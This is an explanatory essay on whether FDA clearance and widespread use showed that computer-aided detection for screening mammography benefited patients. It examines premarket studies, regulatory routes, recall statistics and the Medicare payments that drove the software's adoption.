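# Regulatory clearance versus real-world benefit as evidence that an AI system is safe

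## Screening mammography, CAD and what regulatory clearance certifies

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a clinician to check. It is best known for its use on screening mammograms, breast X-rays offered to women without symptoms to find cancer early. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the first CAD product for mammograms in 1998. By 2008, American radiologists were using CAD on most of the screening mammograms they read. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared examinations read with and without CAD in ordinary clinics, 625,625 in total, and found that CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure they used.

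The puzzle is how CAD could pass regulatory review, spread through a profession and stay in use for years while doing so little. This matters beyond mammography because people often call an AI system safe on the same grounds, that a regulator cleared it and many people have used it for a long time without obvious disaster. CAD's record lets us check those grounds against measured results, although it does not automatically transfer to newer systems, because CAD of this period predates deep learning, the technique behind most current medical AI.

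### Reading a mammogram, with and without CAD

A radiologist checks the X-ray views of each breast for masses, distortions and small calcium deposits, and decides whether to call the woman back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Most women get a clear result and hear nothing more until their next screening.

In the United States one radiologist usually makes this decision, while most European countries use two. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading, with discussion or a third opinion where the two readers disagree, and rate the certainty of the evidence for it as moderate. In Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019), two American physicians, Elmore and Lee, say that the US false-positive rate is two to three times that of some European countries. The number of readers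 is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the health systems differ in other ways too. But it does affect what a trial of CAD can show, because software that helps a lone reader may add nothing to a pair. A study that compares CAD with one unaided reader also does not show whether a second human would have done better.

CAD was introduced as a kind of substitute for that second look. The first product was the ImageChecker M1000. According to its entry in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the radiologist is meant to read the images first, then view the software's marks on regions of interest and return to any that seem to deserve a second review. The stated aim is to reduce "observational oversights", meaning visible cancers that the radiologist failed to notice. Noticing a cancer but judging it harmless is a different mistake, and a mark on the same spot gives the radiologist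 little new information.

*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) gives two further rules for the sequence. Radiologists must not dismiss their own findings because CAD left them unmarked, since the software does not mark every suspicious area. They must also decide for themselves which marks are right, since most are wrong. In one study it cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

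If a radiologist follows this procedure exactly, CAD can add recalls but never remove one. It may catch cancers the radiologist would have missed and may cause healthy women to be recalled, but it cannot cause a missed cancer. That protection is lost if the radiologist reads less carefully because the software will run afterwards, or takes an unmarked area as reassurance.

Most of a radiologist's work with CAD is dismissing its false marks. Lehman and colleagues take the most optimistic estimate in the literature, a 20% gain in sensitivity, and calculate that it would help radiologists find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. The software would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per examination, and the radiologist would have to pick out the mark for the extra cancer from among these.

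FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for companies that make CAD, distinguishes second-reader devices, which show their marks only after an unaided reading, from concurrent devices, which make their marks available throughout the reading. A radiologist using a concurrent device has no finished unaided reading to fall back on.

### Counting right and wrong readings

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. Suppose the radiologists recall 80% of the women with cancer and pass 90% of the women without it.

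| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No cancer | 994 | 8,946 | 9,940 |
| Total | 1,042 | 8,958 | 10,000 |

The 80% is the **sensitivity**, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. The 90% is the **specificity**, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. The **recall rate** is the share of all screened women whom the clinic calls back, here 1,042 in 10,000, or 10.4%. The **positive predictive value** is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 48 in 1,042, or about 4.6%. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by more than 160 to one, so roughly 21 of every 22 recalled women do not have cancer, even though the test correctly clears nine in ten healthy women. If half the women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 89%.

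On the day of the screen, nobody knows which women have cancer, so researchers have to follow them over time. Lehman and colleagues linked the examinations to cancer registries and followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screen, whichever came first. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is an **interval cancer**. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier image and some grew afterwards, so the count doesn't measure only readers' mistakes. It also depends on the time between screens. The European guidelines advise against yearly screening for women aged 50 to 69 and prefer a gap of two years, which leaves more time for such cancers to appear. This makes interval cancer figures from yearly and two-yearly screening hard to compare.

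Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as cancer. **Ductal carcinoma in situ** (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct. Some cases would become invasive cancer and some would never cause harm, and doctors often cannot tell which at diagnosis. Lehman and colleagues followed usual practice and counted DCIS as breast cancer. Under that definition, a device that finds more harmless DCIS has more true positives and a higher cancer detection rate, even though the women diagnosed may have gained nothing.

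Sensitivity and specificity also trade off. A radiologist who recalls women on slight suspicion finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. A **receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve** shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold for suspicion changes. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and perfect reading gives an area of 1.

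The curve helps distinguish two possible effects of CAD. It might make radiologists better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, which lifts the whole curve. Or it might just make them more willing to recall women, which moves them along the same curve. If CAD raised sensitivity in the example from 80% to 85% and lowered specificity from 90% to 88%, radiologists would find 3 more cancers and recall 199 more healthy women. A company could truthfully advertise the 3 extra cancers found, but radiologists might have got the same result without software by lowering their threshold for recall.

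### What the FDA's decision asserts

"FDA-cleared" and "FDA-approved" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. American law has several routes to market for medical devices, and the FDA asserts something different on each. The route depends partly on the device's class, which ranges from Class I for the lowest risk to Class III for the highest.

Premarket approval applies to Class III devices, and FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes it as the most stringent type of application. The ImageChecker reached the market this way. The company must supply enough valid scientific evidence to give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is safe when the probable health benefits of its intended use, with adequate directions and warnings, outweigh any probable risks. It is effective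 when its use "will provide clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. The evidence for effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, though FDA may accept other kinds, including reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA repeats the legal definition of effectiveness, which depends on clinically significant results, and recommends a summary of the ROC curve as the main measure, with sensitivity and specificity alongside. A CAD product, which only marks images, therefore meets the standard if radiologists read more accurately with it in a study. The company does not have to show that the women screened have better outcomes. The agency accepts a reader study, in which clinicians read a fixed set of images with and without the software, as "a possible surrogate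 for a field test" because a field test of a rare disease can require an excessively large number of patients. That is a fair reason in breast screening, with 60 cancers in 10,000 women.

Under the **510(k)** route, named after a section of the device law, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective. About 98% of devices that need premarket review take this route, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a legal defence of the system.

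According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval", and a company that implies otherwise is breaking the law. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review commissioned by the FDA, concluded that clearance was not a determination that a device is safe or effective. The committee reasoned that the chains of predicates lead back to devices on sale before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed. It was not suggesting that any cleared device was unsafe, only that the information to judge was missing. The FDA, however, holds that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision, since reviewers rely in part on an earlier finding of reasonable assurance for the predicate.

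A device cleared as equivalent inherits whatever assurance its predicate had, and these positions differ only over how much that was. Mammography CAD is one of the better cases, because its chain of predicates starts with products that went through premarket approval. In 2020 the FDA moved these products to Class II, where new ones can use the 510(k) route, and it requires their makers to show that the device improves readers' performance. Still, a new product can now cite a predicate from the generation that Lehman and colleagues studied, which brought no benefit, and equivalence to such a device is not evidence of benefit.

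**De Novo** classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency grants a request if regulatory controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and if the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The device can then serve as a predicate for later ones, so a single De Novo decision may support a family of products.

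In the European Union, the CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a device meets the legal requirements for safety and performance. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body designated by a national authority must first check the manufacturer's evidence. No central agency approves the product.

### Safety, performance and benefit

Someone who says that an AI system "has been shown to be safe" may mean that it does no serious harm, that it performs as its maker specifies, or that people are better off when it is used. Each claim needs different evidence. Reports of injuries are evidence about the first, and a test on images with known answers is evidence about the second. The third requires comparing people whose care involved the system with similar people whose care did not. CAD could mark the advertised share of cancers and cause no injuries that a hospital would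 report, and still leave women no better off.

Legal vocabulary makes the confusion worse. In the American regulation, "safe" means that benefits outweigh risks, so a device with no benefit and some risk fails the legal test of safety even if it never seriously harms anyone. Medical researchers use **efficacy** for whether something works under test conditions and **effectiveness** for whether it works in ordinary use. The legal term is "effective", but the controlled studies that the law mainly relies on tend to measure efficacy.

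A useless screening aid can harm women as well as waste money, because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy and has little to gain from another alarm. If CAD lowers specificity by one percentage point among the same 10,000 women and finds no extra cancers, another 99 healthy women will be called back for tests. Some will have biopsies, and some will stay anxious for months. An FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks lists the false results of diagnostic devices as a factor.

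Overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have troubled the patient, is harder to see. A woman with harmless DCIS may have surgery and radiotherapy, and she and her doctor will then believe that her cancer was caught early. It will be counted that way in the statistics, and no one will file an incident report. Lehman and colleagues also estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States, money that could have been spent on something effective.

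How much weight should clearance carry, then, and what else should count? There are four views with something to be said for them:

- Clearance is good evidence, because an independent regulator has examined controlled tests before anyone is exposed to the product.
- Wide adoption and long use are good evidence, because practitioners who work with a system every day would notice and abandon one that failed them.
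- Only outcomes in ordinary practice can settle the matter, because what people need to know is whether patients fare better with the system than without it.
- Monitoring after deployment matters most, because systems and their surroundings change and no single study, before or after release, can vouch for what happens later.

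## The case for clearance as evidence: what the premarket studies of CAD showed

A hospital can rarely test a device properly before buying it, and most of what it hears about the device comes from the company selling it. A regulator can make the company state a definite claim and hand over the supporting data, and can inspect the factory, before any patient depends on the device. A company that knowingly lies to a federal agency commits a crime. Medical journal reviewers and radiologists trying out a demonstration model don't have comparable powers.

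CAD went through this kind of review. R2 Technology, the Californian company behind the ImageChecker, applied in December 1997 and won approval six months later, according to the FDA's database entry. The agency's panel of expert advisers backed the device unanimously, according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. R2 hoped that choosing premarket approval would force its rivals through the same demanding process and reduce their number, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

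The narrow scope of the FDA's review can also count in its favour. At an FDA workshop on evaluating such software (FDA, 1996), Harry Burke of New York Medical College argued that reviewers should judge diagnostic software by its accuracy, not its efficacy, because a diagnosis is a prediction. On this view, the regulator checks that a device does what its maker claims, and physicians, who know their patients, decide whether it is useful.

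The other main argument is that requiring field tests would delay useful software. A rough calculation supports the FDA's concern about the size of these tests. To show that its software raises sensitivity from 80% to 88%, a company comparing two separate groups of women would need about 325 women with cancer in each group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At 60 cancers per 10,000 screens, that means about 54,000 women in each group, followed for about a year. A trial that counted deaths would have to be much larger and longer, and if the software worked, women would go without it in the meantime. Even the existing requirements can delay products. AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck* describes a backlog of CAD applications at the time of the agency's March 2008 hearings.

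This argument is only as strong as the quicker evidence, which for CAD was the evidence the FDA reviewed before approving it.

### The evidence for three devices

When the FDA (1998) announced its approval of the ImageChecker, it reported that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 to almost 88 in every 100 cancers. The agency had relied on its panel's advice and on R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The announcement could suggest to readers that radiologists had used the software and found eight more cancers in every hundred.

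The published research had a different design. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne (2000) started with 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities and obtained the previous mammogram for 427 of them. Panels of radiologists judged whether the cancer was visible on the earlier film and suspicious enough to justify a recall. The software then analysed the same films.

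In January 2002, the FDA approved two rival products based on studies with the same design. One was the MammoReader, made by Intelligent Systems Software. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence for it. The other was Second Look, made by CADx Medical Systems. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes its trials. The two products are easy to confuse because iCAD is now listed as the owner of both and the MammoReader's record is under the name Second Look.

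| | ImageChecker | MammoReader | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mammograms studied | 427 | 327 | 377 |
| What the panel knew | Blinded | Had the later films and reports | Blinded; others then matched locations |
| Lesion worth acting on | 115 | 109 | 177 |
| Of these, marked by the software | 89 (77%) | 75 (69%) | 111 (63%) |
| Recall rate without CAD | 8.3% | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| Recall rate with CAD | 7.6% | 18.1% | 17.2% |

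The recall rates come from separate exercises on ordinary screening mammograms.

Burhenne counted the 115 films as misses, which gave the original radiologists a sensitivity of 79% (427 out of 427 + 115). The paper concluded that CAD could have cut their misses by 77%. If radiologists had acted on every correct mark, their sensitivity would have risen to 95%. The FDA's figure of 88 is much more cautious, and may have come from another estimate in its announcement. The agency estimated that of every 20 cancers missed in screening, radiologists overlook ten and see the other ten but judge them benign. A detection aid can help only with the ten they overlook, and 77% of ten is 7.7, which raises the number found from 80 to "almost 88". The FDA did not show its calculation, so this is a guess. If it is right, the FDA estimated the eight extra cancers from marks on old films rather than counting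 them.

For the MammoReader, three radiologists reviewed each case alongside the later film and its report, and judged whether the lesion would warrant a recall if someone pointed it out. Each case counted as the fraction of radiologists who thought it actionable, so agreement by two of the three counted as two-thirds of a case, and the total came to 109. The software had marked 75 of these, or 23% of all 327 earlier films, on average 14 months before the films on which doctors found the cancer. The FDA accepted this but added that 23% might be too high, because the radiologists already knew where the cancer was.

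CADx did more to discount its own result. If only one of three blinded panellists had picked out a lesion, a mark on it counted for one-third, since a radiologist shown the mark might well dismiss it. This cut the count of marked cancers from 111 to 80.3. The FDA then divided by 306, the number of earlier films on which a lesion was visible or might have been, and concluded that Second Look reduced missed cancers by at least 26.2%. The FDA had a fair reason to say "at least", since a panellist who passed over a lesion may not have noticed it, and a mark would have helped with that. But the panellists were also very ready to recommend further work-up. At least one of the three did so in 313 of the 377 cases, and in 136 of those no recommendation matched the place where the cancer later appeared. Radiologists in a busy clinic may be less willing to act on a mark.

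### From a mark on an old film to a benefit for the woman

These results imply better health only if the software marks the lesion, the radiologist acts on the mark, the woman gets her diagnosis earlier, and the earlier diagnosis helps her.

The software did well when the companies tested its marking directly. Second Look marked most of the actionable lesions on old films and 85% of 930 cancers on the mammograms that had led to their diagnosis. It was also consistent, marking the lesion in 745 of 750 runs when CADx ran 25 cancer cases ten times on each of three machines.

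It is much less certain whether radiologists would have acted on the marks, because none of the three studies of old films had a radiologist look at the marks and then decide. The panel assessed the lesion, the software marked the film, and analysts combined the results afterwards. Each panellist also had only one known lesion to consider and no false marks to dismiss. By contrast, the MammoReader placed 1,099 marks on 300 routine examinations, and the FDA assumed that virtually all of them were false.

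Radiologists did work with the marks in the studies of recall rates, but those studies used ordinary screening examinations, which contain very few cancers. In one, ten radiologists read mammograms from 3,946 women, first alone and then with Second Look's marks. They recommended 657 women for work-up before seeing the marks and 20 more afterward. The FDA's summary doesn't include how many of those 20 had cancer, but the number could have shown little about the software's benefit. At 60 cancers per 10,000 women, there would be about 24 cancers in the group. Unaided radiologists might miss five of them, and a 26% reduction in misses would be about one woman. The companies therefore estimated the benefit from studies in which nobody used the software, and measured the additional work-ups in studies with almost no cancers to find.

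The recall figures also have problems. The FDA called the increase in recalls with Second Look statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals before and after overlapped. That comparison suits two separate groups of women, but here the same radiologists reread the same films. The net change consisted entirely of additional recalls, as expected from the procedure, so the increase, though small, is hard to attribute to chance.

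The radiologists in the same study had recommended work-up for 13.3% of women in the months before the trial. During the trial, they recommended it for 16.6% before looking at the software's marks. The FDA took this to mean that ordinary variation is larger than any effect of the software. It could also mean that radiologists read differently when they know that they are in a study, or that a machine is about to check their work. At the 1996 workshop, David Zahniser of Cytyc, a company working on cervical smear tests, had said that taking part in any trial raises people's attention, and he had asked for two-armed trials to control for it.

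The recall rate fell slightly after the ImageChecker was installed. If radiologists used the software as instructed, it could only add recalls, so something else must have changed between the two periods. That change could have hidden a small increase caused by the software.

For the MammoReader, ten radiologists each read 150 cases with the software and a different 150 without it. The recall rate was three percentage points higher with the software, with a 95% confidence interval of one to five. The effect varied between radiologists. One recalled 19% of women without the software and 30% with it, while three recalled fewer with it. In 10,000 women, a rise of three points means 300 extra recalls. If all 60 women with cancer had been screened before, and if the 23% estimate were right, the software would have brought forward about 14 diagnoses. That is around 21 extra recalls for each earlier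 diagnosis, on favourable assumptions. The FDA judged the increase acceptable, and many women might agree, but that judgement depends on an estimate of benefit that the agency itself suspected was too high.

The companies inferred from the dates on the films that the diagnosis would have come earlier. But a recalled woman may not be correctly diagnosed, because a small lesion can look harmless on further imaging and the clinic may send her home. The 14 months is therefore the time that could have been gained if the work-up had identified the cancer.

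The studies did not follow anyone's treatment or survival, so they did not test whether the women would have been better off with earlier detection. In its 1998 announcement, the FDA relied on the general principle that earlier detection makes a cure more likely. That is reasonable for breast cancer on average, but some of these cancers were probably just as curable 14 months later.

No trial in the MammoReader summary compared the software with a second radiologist, although the FDA described it there as an alternative to double reading. In 1998, Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, had told Diagnostic Imaging that the ImageChecker was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

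### The claim on the label

The size of the promised benefit varied considerably. In 1998, R2 claimed 12,800 additional tumours for every 100,000 cancers detected, according to California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER*. In 2000, its executives claimed 14,200 for a new version of the software, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New version of R2 Technology’s CAD system clears FDA*. The FDA allowed an efficacy claim of 30,500 in that version's labelling.

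In February 2002 the FDA approved a replacement claim, which Beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, a database entry on the device, quotes in full. Under the new wording, the ImageChecker could lead to earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers that screening currently detects (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 27.4%), but only in women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before. This was a large correction, because the old wording made it easy for readers to apply the 30.5% figure to everyone, including women at their first screen, who have no earlier film to examine. The FDA had put a similar warning in its summary for the MammoReader a month earlier.

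A defender of clearance can fairly cite this as the system working, since the agency narrowed a claim that a company would have been happy to keep. Hologic, which had taken over the ImageChecker, later repeated the narrower claim in *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), its manual for software that reads digital mammograms. It acknowledged that the 23.4% came from retrospective studies of the film-based version, but it omitted the confidence interval and changed "could result" to "can result". Hologic also advised clinics to monitor carefully how the software affected their own results, which is good advice but odd to find beside a figure from old films.

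Testing new versions on old cases raised another difficulty. R2 tested its 2000 software on data from the trials behind the original approval, and reported that it marked 98% of microcalcifications and 86% of masses, with 20% fewer marks overall. Reusing cases is convenient and makes versions easy to compare, but developers who know which cancers the last version missed can tune the next one to catch those without making it any better on new patients. There is no sign that R2 did this deliberately, but it can happen unintentionally. The FDA now discourages reusing test cases. If a company does so anyway, the agency recommends drawing the cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, keeping them away from the developers and logging everyone who gets access.

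### What makers of CAD must show now

The main weakness in the early evidence was that radiologists were not tested using the software on films with enough cancers to give a meaningful result. Modern reader studies address this. A company might assemble 300 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer, and use biopsies and follow-up to establish which are which. A group of radiologists then reads every case both with and without the software. In each reading, the radiologist first decides whether to recall the woman, which gives sensitivity and specificity, and then rates how suspicious the images look on, say, a 100-point scale, which gives the ROC curve. The statistical analysis allows for differences between radiologists as well as between cases, so that one reader who responds unusually strongly to the software cannot produce the overall result alone.

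The order in which radiologists read cases with and without the software can affect the results. For software that they may consult at any time, the FDA suggests separate sessions at least four weeks apart, so that they forget the images. They read half the cases with the software in the first session and the other half with it in the second. For software that works as a second reader, the radiologist can read each case alone and then see the marks immediately. This is quicker, but a radiologist who knows that help is coming may read less carefully at first, which makes the software look more useful than it is. One remedy is to withhold the marks on some cases and tell the radiologist which ones only after the first reading. The MammoReader's recall study already worked this way.

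These methods now have some legal force. When the agency moved mammography CAD from Class III to Class II, in FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), it attached "special controls", which are requirements specific to this type of device. The text of the rule, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* sets out, requires makers to do the following:

- describe the algorithm and its limitations
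- fix the test methods and data in advance
- demonstrate that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population" when clinicians follow the instructions
- include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each
- explain in the labelling how to read with the device, who should use it, when it may fail and how the tests turned out

When the FDA lowered the device's class, it also set out a more relevant test than the one CAD had passed in 1998. The rule allows some flexibility, since it lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable", and the guidance lets a company compare its product directly with a predicate.

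In explaining the change, the FDA noted that the safety profiles of CAD devices in the two classes looked similar, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Reclassifies Image Analyzers from Class III to Class II Devices* presented the lighter process as a way to give patients faster access. Neither reason was about benefit. Lehman and colleagues had already reported that CAD did not improve accuracy in ordinary clinics, so faster access was worth having only if the newer products were better than the old ones.

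Even a good reader study takes place outside the clinic. In its guidance, the FDA warns that radiologists may read differently when cancer is unusually common in the test set, or when no patient's care depends on their answer. A later section covers how far this explains what happened to CAD.

### Whether outsiders can check

One objection to relying on clearance is that few people can see the evidence the regulator reviewed. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025. It looked for evidence on six principles from an international guideline: fairness, universality (whether the device works across sites), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Of the 519 summaries analysed, 24.7% contained no evidence on any of the six principles, and none covered them all. Robustness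 appeared in 57.6% and explainability in only 3.5%. Later summaries were not significantly more likely to cover at least three principles.

The true result on this measure may be worse, because Salih and colleagues dropped 586 of their initial 1,105 summaries for containing nothing relevant to the criteria. If those count as blanks, about 65% of all the summaries contained no evidence on any principle. But the measure is only loosely related to whether a device works. A company could report an excellent reader study and still score nothing for explainability. It could also earn a point for a heat map showing which parts of an image the algorithm relied on, even if the map helped no patients.

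The FDA's defenders can reply that the agency sees far more than it publishes, and Salih and colleagues concede that they did not have the confidential submissions. A thin summary is therefore poor evidence of a thin review. But a hospital that cannot see the data has to trust the agency's judgement in general, so it would want to know how often the agency's favourable decisions turn out well.

The two summaries from 2002 are detailed enough for a careful reader to find the unblinded panel, the discounted marks and the 20 extra recalls, so secrecy was not the main problem in CAD's case. The FDA itself pointed out some of the weaknesses, and approved the devices as reasonably safe and effective "when used in accordance with the instructions for use".

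Approval of the early devices is therefore evidence that the software consistently marked most visible cancers, including some that radiologists had missed on earlier films, and that the FDA considered the likely gain worth the extra recalls. Clearance since 2020 can support the stronger claim that clinicians in a controlled test read more accurately with the device than without it.

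## The case for adoption and long use as evidence

In 2008, radiologists used computer-aided detection to read 4.3 million screening mammograms for patients on Medicare alone (the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over). No premarket study comes close to that number. A reader study would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 examinations, but at that volume the fault would occur about 43 times a year. Ordinary use also includes old scanners, unusual patients and tired staff, which test sets tend to leave out.

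The users are also experts with good reasons to care. A radiologist who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face a lawsuit, and one who has to dismiss false marks loses time on nearly every examination. If the software were useless, we might expect radiologists to notice and switch it off. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, quotes one of them, Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Commission. Lee compared CAD to a spell-check and said that she couldn't imagine a practice adopting a technology solely to make extra money. (She wasn't using CAD in her own practice at the time.)

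The FDA's rules give this view some support, since they let experience with a marketed device count as evidence.

### Formal versions of the argument

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating chemical plant. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, lets a manufacturer justify a component as "proven in use" if operating records show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely.

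The standard's statistical guidance requires that past demands on the component resemble future ones, that the recorded runs be independent, and that there be an adequate way to detect any failure. To claim with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs about 30,000 recorded demands without a failure. If the component or its surroundings change, the engineer must reassess whether that record still supports the claim.

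The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows what can go wrong when failures go unseen. Its maker reused software from an older machine, the Therac-20, which had a good record. The Therac-20 had one of the faults that later proved deadly, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses, so operators noticed only blown fuses. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection and gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987.

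The 510(k) route is a much looser version of the proven-in-use argument. A proven-in-use argument needs records of how the old component performed, but a predicate, the older device that a new one is compared to, only has to be legally on sale. A new device can therefore be cleared even if nobody ever checked how patients fared with the predicate.

Small differences can also add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose each new product is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, a gap too small for a modest study to detect. After five generations, the latest product would be ten points less sensitive than the first, although every comparison had looked acceptable.

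The actual chains involve larger jumps than this. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third descended from products that did not use AI. Researchers have also mapped the chains of 98 CAD devices for various parts of the body, most of them triage tools that flag urgent scans for early reading. They found significant differences in clinical function between devices and their claimed predicates. Peer-reviewed papers covered only 13 of the 98, and only two had been tested in prospective studies. Many of these devices may work well, but a hospital can learn little about software that reorders its queue of scans from years of experience with software that marks suspicious spots.

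### How CAD spread

Several research groups measured the use of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, led a study of older Medicare patients, which Health Imaging's *AIM* reports on. Yee's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* covers a later study. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted Medicare claims nationwide. Lehman and colleagues used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of mammography registries. John Keen, a Chicago physician, led surveys of clinics, which Radiology Business describes.

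| Year | Share using CAD | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Under 5% | US screening mammograms | Lehman and colleagues |
| 2003 | 27% | Screens of Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 | Health Imaging |
| 2004 | 39% | All Medicare screens | *How widely is computer-aided detection used…* |
| 2006 | 61% | Screens of older Medicare patients | Yee |
| 2008 | 74% | All Medicare screens | *How widely is computer-aided detection used…* |
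| 2012 | 83% | Screens in the consortium | Lehman and colleagues |
| 2016 | 92% | Facilities with digital mammography | Radiology Business |

The last figure can't be compared directly with the others, because a facility counts as a user even if some of its radiologists ignore the marks. It comes from a random sample of 400 of the roughly 8,500 certified facilities, according to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). Still, the rise is steep, and it began when the payment rules changed.

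In 2000, Congress required Medicare to pay extra for new mammography technologies. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) put this into effect from April 2001. Medicare would add $15, or 22%, to its usual limit of $69.23 when a clinic converted a film mammogram to digital form and analysed it for abnormalities. The fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) was $17.14 in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

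Only $3.31 of the $19.13 was for the radiologist's work. The other $15.82 was the "technical component", which covers equipment and running costs and goes to whoever provides them. At the 2003 rate, a clinic that performed 10,000 examinations a year with CAD would collect about $191,000, including about $158,000 for the technical component. This may help explain why CAD was more common in private offices than in hospitals in 2008 (81% of Medicare screens, compared with 70%), although the gap is modest and could have other causes.

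Sources differ on why Congress acted before anyone knew whether CAD worked in ordinary clinics. Fenton's group, as Health Imaging reports, pointed out that manufacturers lobbied for Medicare coverage because they saw it as critical to early marketing. Members of Congress may also have feared appearing to deny women an advance against breast cancer. Congress also had no independent body to consult, because it had abolished its own office for assessing technology in 1995. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, instead describe the higher payments as a response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, which low fees had caused.

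Mun and colleagues also compare mammography CAD with the many CAD tools that researchers developed for other kinds of image. Those tools often had good sensitivity and specificity, but most never left the laboratory, and insurers didn't pay for them. The comparison is imperfect because screening mammography suits CAD unusually well. It is a single type of examination, done in large numbers, with a yes-or-no result. But the other tools also struggled because they offered no substantial clinical advantage, and mammography CAD was adopted despite the same shortcoming.

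Payment alone was probably not enough to get clinics to adopt the technology. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) warned, just as the Medicare payments were starting, that a favourable coverage decision does not guarantee adoption.

### Why radiologists kept it

*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes four reasons for CAD's popularity from Donald Berry, a statistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. CAD came with digital mammography equipment, Medicare paid for it ($16.50 per examination in 2008), readers found its marks comforting, and the marks might help in a malpractice suit.

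The first reason became more important over time. In 2003, only 5% of screening mammograms in the consortium were digital and read with CAD, but clinics then replaced their film equipment. The manufacturer Hologic told Nafziger that customers ordered CAD with more than 90% of its diagnostic workstations. These clinics were adding CAD to a much larger purchase that they were making anyway. Hologic's marketing director, Jim Culley, said, "I don't find it surprising that reimbursement drives behavior," and added that more than 40 peer-reviewed studies supported CAD.

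Fear of malpractice suits gave radiologists two reasons to use CAD. A radiologist accused of missing a cancer could point out that the software had missed it too, and once most clinics had CAD, a radiologist without it might have to explain its absence to a jury. Fenton told Yee that radiologists had a legitimate concern about missing cancers, and that CAD was designed to increase detection. Using CAD did not require greed or bad faith, since a conscientious radiologist who had read the early studies, feared missing a cancer and found the software already installed would have used it.

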